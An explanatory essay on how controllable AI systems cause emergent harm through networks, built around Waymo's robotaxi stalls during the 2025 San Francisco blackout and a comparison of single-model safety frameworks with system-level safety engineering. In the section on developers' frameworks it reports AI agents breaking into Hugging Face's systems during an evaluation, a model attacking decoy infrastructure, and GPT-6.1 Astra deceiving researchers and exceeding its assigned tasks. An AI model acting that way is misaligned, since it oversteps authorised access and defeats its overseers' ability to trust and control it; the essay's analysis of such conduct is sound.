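# How controllable AI systems can contribute to harm through networks of people and devices, and what safety assessment must cover

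## The question, and the San Francisco robotaxi case

Developers and regulators mostly judge the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in isolation, by examining what it can do and how it behaves in tests. In use, it interacts with people, institutions, devices and other software. These interactions can cause harm even when every part works as its makers intended and its operators can switch it off. Researchers disagree about how serious such harm could become and whether anyone can foresee it by testing systems one at a time. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 provides a small example with an unusually full public record.

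### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric, the local utility, cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car would first send a request to remote staff to confirm that it could go. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff answer specific queries from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice. They do not steer the cars. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

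In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said the trouble began at about 5 pm, some five hours after the first signals went dark. Requests for confirmation then rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Cars wait for a reply after sending a request, so some stood at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or return them to depots. It had begun returning cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. But the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a public statement issued a few days after the outage. The company said there that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they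 had worked well enough in smaller outages.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, gives the city's account of the evening. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm came upon a stationary Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire unit heading to a working fire while a dispatcher was on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes. City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday.

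These accounts are mostly consistent, but the backlog of requests does not explain one incident. At about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was in the way. This was hours before requests surged, and Waymo says its cars were crossing dark signals without notable trouble at that point. The city conceded that it could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis.

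The widely repeated figure of over 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis, which the county transportation authority, SFCTA, gave after a hearing in March 2026, counts stops rather than cars. According to Waymo's filing, 829 cars were in the outage area between noon and 11 pm. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. That is an average of roughly two per car. After asking Waymo, The Voice of San Francisco also concluded that the figure counts stops. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The rest were the 63 manual retrievals that SFCTA reported.

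Even the figure of 1,593 is a poor measure of the queue for remote staff, because it includes stops behind other traffic. An ambulance crew would care more about how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's representatives declined to answer when the city's supervisors asked how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### How the queue works

In the first days after the blackout, several specialists suspected that it had knocked out the mobile networks linking the cars to remote staff, but Waymo's explanation does not require a network failure. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how cars and staff can all work as intended and still cause a jam.

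Suppose 300 cars are driving in a blacked-out district, each meets a dark signal every two minutes, and remote staff can clear 10 requests a minute. Together the cars meet 150 dark signals a minute. If they send a request at 5% of them, 7.5 requests arrive each minute and the staff keep up. If they send one at 10%, 15 arrive and a queue forms. The queue does not grow for ever, because a waiting car meets no further signals. With n cars waiting, the number of new requests per minute is

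(300 − n) × 0.5 × 0.10 = (300 − n) × 0.05.

The queue stops growing when this equals the 10 that staff can clear, which happens at n = 100. A third of the fleet is then standing still. Each car waits ten minutes for an answer, drives for about twenty, and joins the queue again. The queue builds quickly, reaching 50 cars after 14 minutes and about 95 after an hour.

Every car has followed its rule. Each one stops, sends a request when the software calls for it, and stays put until somebody answers, which is the cautious thing to do at any one junction. The jam can appear even if the rate of requests doesn't change. At a rate of 5%, 300 cars caused no difficulty, but if the fleet doubles to 600 with the same staff, the queue settles at 200 cars. An engineer testing a single car would get identical results at both fleet sizes. This is presumably why Waymo said it was refining its checks to match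 its current scale.

The arithmetic leaves out the effect of traffic jams. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, writes that he was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that such a jam is hard to clear for a company that treats each car as independent instead of as part of a broader system. If disorder on the roads raised the share of signals at which cars send a request from 10% to 15%, the queue in the example would settle at about 167 cars. But cars in jammed traffic also reach fewer signals per minute, which reduces the number of requests, and nobody has published the data that would show which effect was larger in San Francisco.

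Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, had already used queueing models to estimate how many remote helpers American cities would need if a tenth of all vehicles were driverless. They dismissed one helper per active car as extreme, since it was "highly unlikely" that all vehicles would need help simultaneously. They did allow for requests arriving in bunches, which raised their estimate for New York from 103 helpers with standard arrivals to 122 with highly bursty ones. That increase of less than a fifth may be ample when cars run into separate difficulties that sometimes coincide, but a blackout gives a whole fleet the same difficulty in the same hour.

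### What kind of harm this was

A *controllable* system is one whose operators can direct, correct and stop it. Waymo's fleet fits this description, with a reservation about capacity. When San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he called the company's chief executive and asked for their immediate removal, and by his account the company complied. The cars followed their instructions all evening, but the operators could not supply enough of them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The operators had enough capacity to control the fleet when requests were scattered, but too little for that evening's requests. This seems more exact than saying that the fleet was out of control while they could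 not answer it. Stopping the fleet also takes time. The city logged its largest volume of reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

None of the cars took a *direct catastrophic action*, in which a system itself causes loss on a very large scale. An example would be an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools or devices, disabling a power grid. AI developers' safety frameworks cover such actions. They also cover misuse, such as when a model helps people build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks.

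The *network* around a system consists of the people, institutions, devices and other software that it affects and that affect it. For a single Waymo car that evening, the network included the signals, the remote staff, the dispatchers on hold and the ambulance. Less obviously, it also included every other Waymo car, because even cars on opposite sides of the city shared a queue.

*Emergent harm* is harm that arises from the interaction of parts and that no part would cause alone. A single car requesting confirmation would normally have received a quick answer and moved on. The ambulance delay fits this pattern because it happened during the hour of the backlog, though neither filing shows what the car involved was waiting for.

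The backlog came from a *common response*, in which many units react in the same way to the same signal at the same time. Human drivers also coped badly with the dark junctions, and police had to direct traffic. But human drivers hesitate for different lengths of time, and they don't wait for permission from an office that is also answering several hundred others.

*Feedback* is a loop in which an effect acts back on its own cause. The loop is amplifying if the effect strengthens the cause and damping if the effect weakens it. The queue example has a damping loop, because standing cars send no new requests. The loop would be amplifying if congestion made cars send more requests and those requests caused more congestion.

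*Tight coupling* means links so direct and fast that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. San Francisco's streets were not tightly coupled. Hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge, and most of another hour passed before the suspension. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. People had time to intervene but acted late, so this is an easier case than a network in which the same sequence takes seconds.

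A *single-system evaluation* tests the capabilities and behaviour of one AI model or product by itself. For a driverless car, testers might stage a dark junction on a track or in simulation and check that the car stops, yields and requests help when it should. They might also compare its crash record with that of human drivers. For a language model, they ask about dangerous subjects, try to provoke forbidden behaviour, and give the model tasks in a closed environment. Such tests give useful evidence about safety. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager told the supervisors that the company's cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers, and nothing that happened in December contradicts that figure. But the balance between help requests arriving and being cleared depends on the fleet, its staff and the state of the city together, so testing one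 car cannot measure it.

### Three questions to keep apart

The evidence from San Francisco indicates that harm of this kind occurs, at least on a modest scale. However, the backlog explanation relies on Waymo's own data. On 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative refused to tell the state commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the stoppage count three weeks later, but the city still can't check the company's account independently because it has no access to the stoppages' locations and durations.

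The December traffic jam does not show whether such harm can become catastrophic. The city's filing describes delays but no deaths. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road, and the city's departments likewise pointed to the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake and to the need to keep evacuation routes open. Their concern is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. To support it, someone would have to show that the measures that ended the December jam, such as tow trucks, firefighters moving cars and the suspension of service, would fail or come too late in a larger emergency with a larger fleet. The case is even less informative about structural risk, which arises more slowly as a technology changes incentives and relations.

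Earlier warnings suggest that an assessment could have caught the problem. Smith and a fellow law professor, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. In June 2025 the city's dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that a blackout was not an edge case, since "California loses power all the time." The remedies were also ordinary. Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and it can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars don't need to contact remote staff, one of its directors told the city's supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

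However, warnings that came true look better in hindsight than they were, and fixing one trigger leaves the others. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). This time the trigger was not dark traffic signals. Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary that California's rules did not adequately cover how autonomous vehicles operate during major incidents. In the letter, which ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes, he also cited reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency crews had not worked as designed, a more ordinary failure of control than any in the December record.

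Waymo paused its entire San Francisco service in November ahead of further storms, after its cars had caused backups on flooded streets (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). A pause is simple and it works, but the drawback, as Smith had pointed out in July, is that a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency-room technician still has to reach the hospital.

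## The case for judging each AI system by itself

Testing one Waymo car could not have shown how long the queue for remote staff would grow. This is a gap in single-system evaluation, but little reason to abandon it. The companies that build the most capable AI models rely, for good reasons, on such tests to guard against dangers far worse than a traffic jam.

### How the developers' frameworks work

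OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets out which dangers the company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies share several parts, including capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new precautions.

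OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a short list of dangers. The company confines it to "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead there: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To get onto the list, a danger must meet five criteria:

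1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: the harm could plausibly reach the bar just given.
4. Net new: nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm at once, or it is bound to follow because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

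OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each capability. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development as well. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

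The tests aim to find the most a determined adversary could get out of the model. Testers use a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software, and OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound. Automated tests come first, and expert trials or laboratory studies can follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges from the results whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reviews a report on the safeguards, which must address both malicious users and a *misaligned* model, one that causes harm of its own accord. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

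OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it concluded that the model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and further testing confirmed this, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In one trial, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained it to refuse more, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and describes the remaining precautions in its *Safety overview* (2026).

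Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a similar structure. The company defines critical capability levels, tests for them, and prepares precautions for models that reach them. In April 2026 it added a new type of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some domains. Its assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, evaluates the new levels favourably but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

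Anthropic has moved further from this pattern. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy matched capability levels with required precautions, and the company promised to pause if it could not put those precautions in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for risk reports and their external review. The old safety levels are now in an appendix. A written argument about overall risk seems to have taken over much of the role of fixed thresholds, but the company's stated purpose is still to reduce catastrophic risks from AI systems.

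### Why start with the model

A developer controls little beyond its own model. OpenAI could delay Astra, retrain it and limit who used which functions. It cannot redesign a customer's bank or hospital, and it often won't know in advance which banks or hospitals will use the model. A precaution built into the model applies everywhere the model is used, whereas each hospital needs a new assessment.

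Judging each AI system by itself matters most for direct catastrophic actions and misuse. A model that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous in almost any setting, so an evaluator can learn a great deal about the danger without describing the setting. Timing also matters because nobody can recall a recipe for a pathogen once it has spread, and a single company's last chance to stop it is before the model's release.

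Tests of a model can also be repeated, whereas the San Francisco blackout can't be rerun with half as many cars. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model that ignores decoys might still behave differently elsewhere, but the comparison holds everything fixed except the model.

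Judging each system by itself also makes it easier to assign blame. If a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold and releases it without safeguards, everyone knows who made the decision. Blame was harder to assign after the San Francisco blackout, and when many parties contribute to a harm, each can blame the others.

A defender of single-system evaluation can even cite the robotaxi case as support. Waymo responded to the December jam partly by changing what its cars do in a regional outage, which is a repair to the product. The defender can therefore argue that the jam exposed a missing test, which testers can now add. That is partly right, but the test needs a fleet, a staff and a district full of traffic signals without power, so the system being tested is larger than a single car.

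### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

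Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a more detailed report from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had planned the release for October and expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Reports differ on how final OpenAI's decision was. Beaumont calls it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, writes that the company would not release the model.

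This is good evidence for testing models individually. A company gave up a planned launch because of what it found by examining the model, before any customer had used it. But the company was testing for failures of control, and it found a model that disobeyed. That result doesn't show what the same tests would reveal about a controllable system that does harm through its connections.

OpenAI also sets the bar itself and can change it. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's 2025 revision dropped an earlier rule against releasing any model above "medium risk". OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.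 How cautiously a company treats its own model can therefore depend on what other companies release, and testing that model would not reveal this.

### Which harms fall outside

The five criteria date from April 2025, and OpenAI still uses them. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September it applied the framework's definition of Critical to Astra. A revision is overdue by OpenAI's own standard, because in 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI had still only promised the update, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

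The changes announced so far mostly move checks earlier in a model's development. OpenAI has tightened the isolation and monitoring of models in training, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any large training run of a certain kind continues. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the heading for the period after release is still protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale", which does not cover harm involving an obedient model and well-meaning users.

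The criteria can cover slow harms because they require a harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", not both. A harm that builds up over decades can therefore qualify if nobody could feasibly repair it. A slow harm that people could in principle reverse does not qualify, even if they are unlikely to do so. "Measurable" refers to the model's capabilities, not the harm.

Emergent harm tends to fail that criterion. Koopman asked about an earthquake in which thousands of robotaxis block the roads. The causal path is plausible, people would feel the harm immediately, and with enough deaths it would count as severe. But no test of a car's abilities would track the danger, which depends on the number of cars and on how many staff are available to respond to them. Other things being equal, a more capable model poses a greater biological weapons risk, whereas a more capable robotaxi may well be less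 dangerous, even though a fleet of them can still block the roads.

OpenAI explicitly excludes one distributed harm, AI persuasion, from its framework. It writes that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that these risks do not fit its criteria. It handles them instead through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, and its separate document for Californian and European law covers harmful manipulation. The framework does not mention other distributed harms, such as an institution gradually losing the ability to work without AI, or many small errors in the same direction. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers less severe harms than those in the framework, but the framework does not base release decisions on them.

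### An argument for a bounded scope

A company has commercial reasons to keep its list short. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper from the University of York, gives a non-commercial reason. The team, which includes safety engineers and philosophers, wants to limit the range of harms that safety engineers must answer for. Like most of their field, they still treat safety as a property of a whole system in its setting, so they do not believe that anyone can establish it by examining a component. They consider a statement about the safety of a model's data, for example, meaningless without the context of use.

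Safety engineering has traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. Safety engineers identify risks, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and decide whether the total risk is acceptable. Governments and research bodies have urged them to also address *systemic harms*, which Fearnley and colleagues define as "broad, widespread negative impacts that extend beyond individuals" to communities, social structures or ecosystems. Their examples include discrimination in court decisions, misinformation and the erosion of democratic norms.

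They object on practical grounds that the methods would break down. Systemic harms are often indirect and slow, and they depend on political decisions, culture and economic structures, so an engineer has no sound way to list them all or estimate their likelihood. They also object on conceptual grounds that "safety" would come to mean the absence of anything bad. The paper quotes the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration on AI safety had stretched the term to "pretty much all values under the sun". It also cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace-safety agency being responsible for discrimination and layoffs too.

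The paper proposes adding psychological harm instead. It sets a low threshold, so that even frustration or sadness counts, and leaves the risk assessment to determine how much is acceptable. It argues that existing methods can handle this kind of harm because psychologists have data and assessment tools, and it illustrates this with a bow-tie diagram. An unwanted event, such as abusive output from a chatbot, goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive measures, such as more adversarial testing, go between the causes and the event.

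The conceptual objection plainly doesn't exclude a blackout. The paper lists damage to infrastructure, injuries and deaths as traditional physical harms, so calling a power cut a safety problem doesn't stretch the term, even if a thousand correctly working devices caused it together. The paper's examples of systemic harm, and the theory of unjust social structures it draws on, point to social injustice. Taken literally, though, its definition of systemic harm might include a national blackout, which is broad and widespread.

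The practical objection applies a little more widely, because it concerns how the harm comes about as well as what kind of harm it is. It has little force against the San Francisco jam, which took hours, stayed within one city and left logs that an engineer could use. It would have more force against a physical disaster caused by years of staff cuts, lost skills and changed incentives. Nobody has a good method for estimating the probability of such a disaster. The objection draws on earlier work which found that system-level risks are in some sense "non-testable", since they cannot be identified from a model's outputs. This finding is also a problem for single-system evaluation, because it shows where tests of models stop working. It leaves open whether some other method could do better.

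The paper's boundary also admits some harms that arise only in the network, as one of its own examples shows. Dora, an automated assistant in Britain's National Health Service, holds routine clinical conversations with patients by telephone. A study of Dora warned that if it takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster. Exhausted clinicians make more mistakes, which can physically harm patients. In this account Dora does its job well, and testing its conversations would not reveal the problem, which comes from how the work is divided between Dora and the staff. Fearnley and colleagues count this as psychological harm and therefore within the scope of safety.

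The scope of safety engineering has also widened before. Safety engineers now consider environmental damage, especially in transport and energy, even though it can be slow and diffuse and depends heavily on politics. The authors cite this as a precedent for adding psychological harm with the help of outside specialists.

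## The case for judging the whole working system

Fearnley and colleagues want to limit what safety engineers must answer for, but even they refuse to call a component safe without knowing where someone will use it. This insistence on context has a long history in safety engineering, and one of its leading advocates is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

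In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson rejects the assumption that accidents will not happen as long as no component fails. To an engineer, a component fails when it does not meet its requirements, so a component that meets all of them can contribute to a disaster without having failed.

One of Leveson's examples is Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the program shut off the engines too early and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both did what their specifications required. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

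The software arguably did have a flaw, which was a bad specification. Leveson would partly agree, since she attributes most software-related losses to errors in requirements. But a tester who compared this program with its requirements would have found nothing wrong, because finding the mistake required considering the legs and the engine control together.

This is why Leveson separates safety from reliability. An engineer can establish a valve's reliability on a test bench, but a statement about its safety is meaningless without information about the plant that uses it. A gun may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable.

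Testing parts separately works as long as each part behaves alone as it does in the whole, no feedback loops connect the parts, and the rules for assembling them are simple. Statistics work for systems with a great many parts that behave more or less at random, because averages over a large population are stable. Leveson is concerned with systems too complex for complete analysis and too organised for averages. A robotaxi fleet can become such a system within hours. On an ordinary day its trips are nearly independent, and an average such as Waymo's crash rate is informative. During a blackout, the same event affects all the cars and they wait in the same queue, so that average is of little use.

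### Safety as a control problem

Leveson explains accidents using a control loop instead of the usual chain of failures. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, has to keep a process within limits called safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. The controller issues commands based on its picture of the process, which feedback keeps up to date. Accidents happen when the loop does not enforce a constraint. The feedback may be missing or late, the picture may be wrong, or nobody may have the job of enforcing the constraint. Each loop has another above it. Managers set limits for operators, regulators for companies, and legislatures for regulators.

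Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), applies this to an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators had briefly stopped a reactor to replace its catalyst pellets and were warming it with liquid ethylbenzene to restart it. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which everyone had believed was impossible, and the reaction produced gas. Meanwhile the liquid in a neighbouring vessel rose above its maximum level, and an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, even though the safety devices worked as designed until the vessels burst. The explosion hit two people nearby with a pressure wave and burning pellets.

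The operators performed less well. They turned up the heat when it was already too high, did not respond to alarms, and never used the manual trip switches. Leveson thinks that most accident reports would stop there. She asks what the operators believed about the process that made these actions seem sensible. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal hotspots, and operators in the control room could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms during a start-up, and thought this one was going too slowly. There were also problems above the operators' level. The composition of the catalyst had changed since tests showed it to be harmless, and nobody had repeated them. Similar reactions had already occurred at other Shell sites without an explosion. Government inspectors checked mainly that the company had the right procedures on paper.

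The same loop fits San Francisco fairly well. A plausible constraint is that no car may stand in a junction longer than a fixed time. Waymo could act by suspending the service, but it lacked good feedback. It set up its alert for surges in requests only afterwards, and it had based its estimate of likely demand on smaller outages. Leveson lists four conditions for controlling any process: a goal, the power to affect the process, a model of it, and the ability to observe it. A company that can reliably stop its system may still lack the last two.

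Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the usual combination of probability and severity. That makes sense for accidents in which nothing breaks at random, but it yields no number that a company could compare with a threshold before releasing a product. There is also little evidence that her approach prevents more accidents than older methods. Tools based on the model are widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but she writes that scientific comparisons with those methods are only beginning.

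### Perrow, and the organisations that seem to escape

Leveson is more optimistic than the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow concluded that "just trying harder" would not be enough to prevent catastrophes in such systems. He identified two dangerous conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Where both conditions are present, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the effects spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because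 they are frequent.

Perrow argued that adding safety equipment does not solve the problem, because it also adds complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

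At about the time Perrow's book appeared, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that could have failed disastrously but had not: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Karlene Roberts looks back on their findings in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Decisions followed rank in routine work, but in an emergency they passed to whoever knew most. Staff trained continually. A carrier had twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered phones, and one sailor watched over another's work. If such habits can keep a dangerous system safe for decades, accidents are less inevitable than Perrow thought.

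Dulac and colleagues, who side with neither camp, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far apart. Similarly, an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. On this reading, the Berkeley cases support Perrow, although this explanation works less well for Diablo Canyon, since a nuclear plant is the kind of system Perrow began with. But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considers is redundancy, or adding backups. Engineers can also use less hazardous materials, remove unnecessary links and fit interlocks, and many of these measures make a system simpler. Engineers needn't foresee every accident, because some measures, such as lifeboats on a ship, help whatever the cause.

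The most useful result of the dispute seems to be that complexity and coupling are partly matters of design, which people accept in exchange for efficiency. One of Waymo's repairs after the blackout reduced coupling by notifying the whole fleet of an outage, which cuts the link that produced the queue.

Roberts acknowledges that most of the Berkeley research still picks organisations that the researchers already regard as reliable, or think should be, which makes it hard to tell whether the organisations' habits explain their records. The original team also studied single units inside much larger bodies, and Roberts asks for more work on organisations that "help other organizations fail". This is the least developed part of the research, and the part that matters most for AI systems that many companies and institutions use together.

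Considering time may partly reconcile the two camps. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report an analysis by Shrivastava and colleagues in which an inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if the system will stop operating before it happens. Meanwhile, local practice drifts away from written procedure because shortcuts save effort and nothing goes wrong. High-reliability habits slow this drift. If those habits lapse and an emergency then suddenly requires everyone to coordinate closely, the organisation is unprepared and Perrow's theory applies.

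### Carrying the argument over to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI to cause more normal accidents, because AI components add complexity and make a system harder for its operators to understand. Software that explains its own errors can help, but they warn that a misleading explanation is worse than an alarm with no explanation. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. This reasoning is by analogy with older control systems and gives no estimate of how often such accidents will happen.

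Roel Dobbe has drawn lessons for AI from Leveson's work. Dobbe argues that technical choices about the model or algorithm cannot make a system safe on their own. The analysis has to be end-to-end, covering the setting of use, the people affected and the institutions around them. Dobbe also objects to treating safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, because this confuses safety with the model's reliability. A chatbot that gives an acceptable answer to every test question has shown something like the reliability of a single component, and the system that uses it may still be unsafe.

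Some scholars of AI governance have built on this to criticise how evaluators usually work, which is to start with a dangerous capability and trace how it could lead to harm. These scholars would start with the harm and work back to the people, organisations and technology that jointly produce it. Otherwise, they fear, each company will reduce the hazard in its own component while the total harm hardly falls. They compare this to the response to Hurricane Katrina. Most attention went to the broken levees, and a new flood-control system cost $14.5 billion, but depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. However, evaluators who start from the harm have to know which harm to look for, whereas a capability test can warn of something nobody has done yet.

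Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar position by considering misuse. Suppose a fraudster asks a language model for an email about an urgent project deadline, with a link to click. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to it. To be sure of refusing such requests, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

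They also argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Adversarial testing should become a service that warns defenders which abilities attackers are about to gain. Outsiders should lead it, because a developer that built the strongest possible attack with its own model would have to admit to knowingly releasing a product that could be used that way.

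Parts of this argument are out of date. In 2024 a model mostly produced text for someone else to use. An AI agent that both builds the web page and sends the emails has far more information about their purpose, although an attacker can still divide the work so that no single agent has all of that information. Narayanan and Kapoor also judged that openly released models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but that was long before GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser. A downstream filter does little to stop an attack that uses a flaw no defender knows about.

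The point about missing information also applies to harm without an attacker, because the software in one robotaxi cannot tell from the junction in front of it how many other cars are waiting for an answer. But the advice to put defences downstream did not suit San Francisco, where the people downstream were ambulance crews, firefighters and dispatchers on hold. They were the last people who should have had to solve the problem, and Waymo could make the best repairs.

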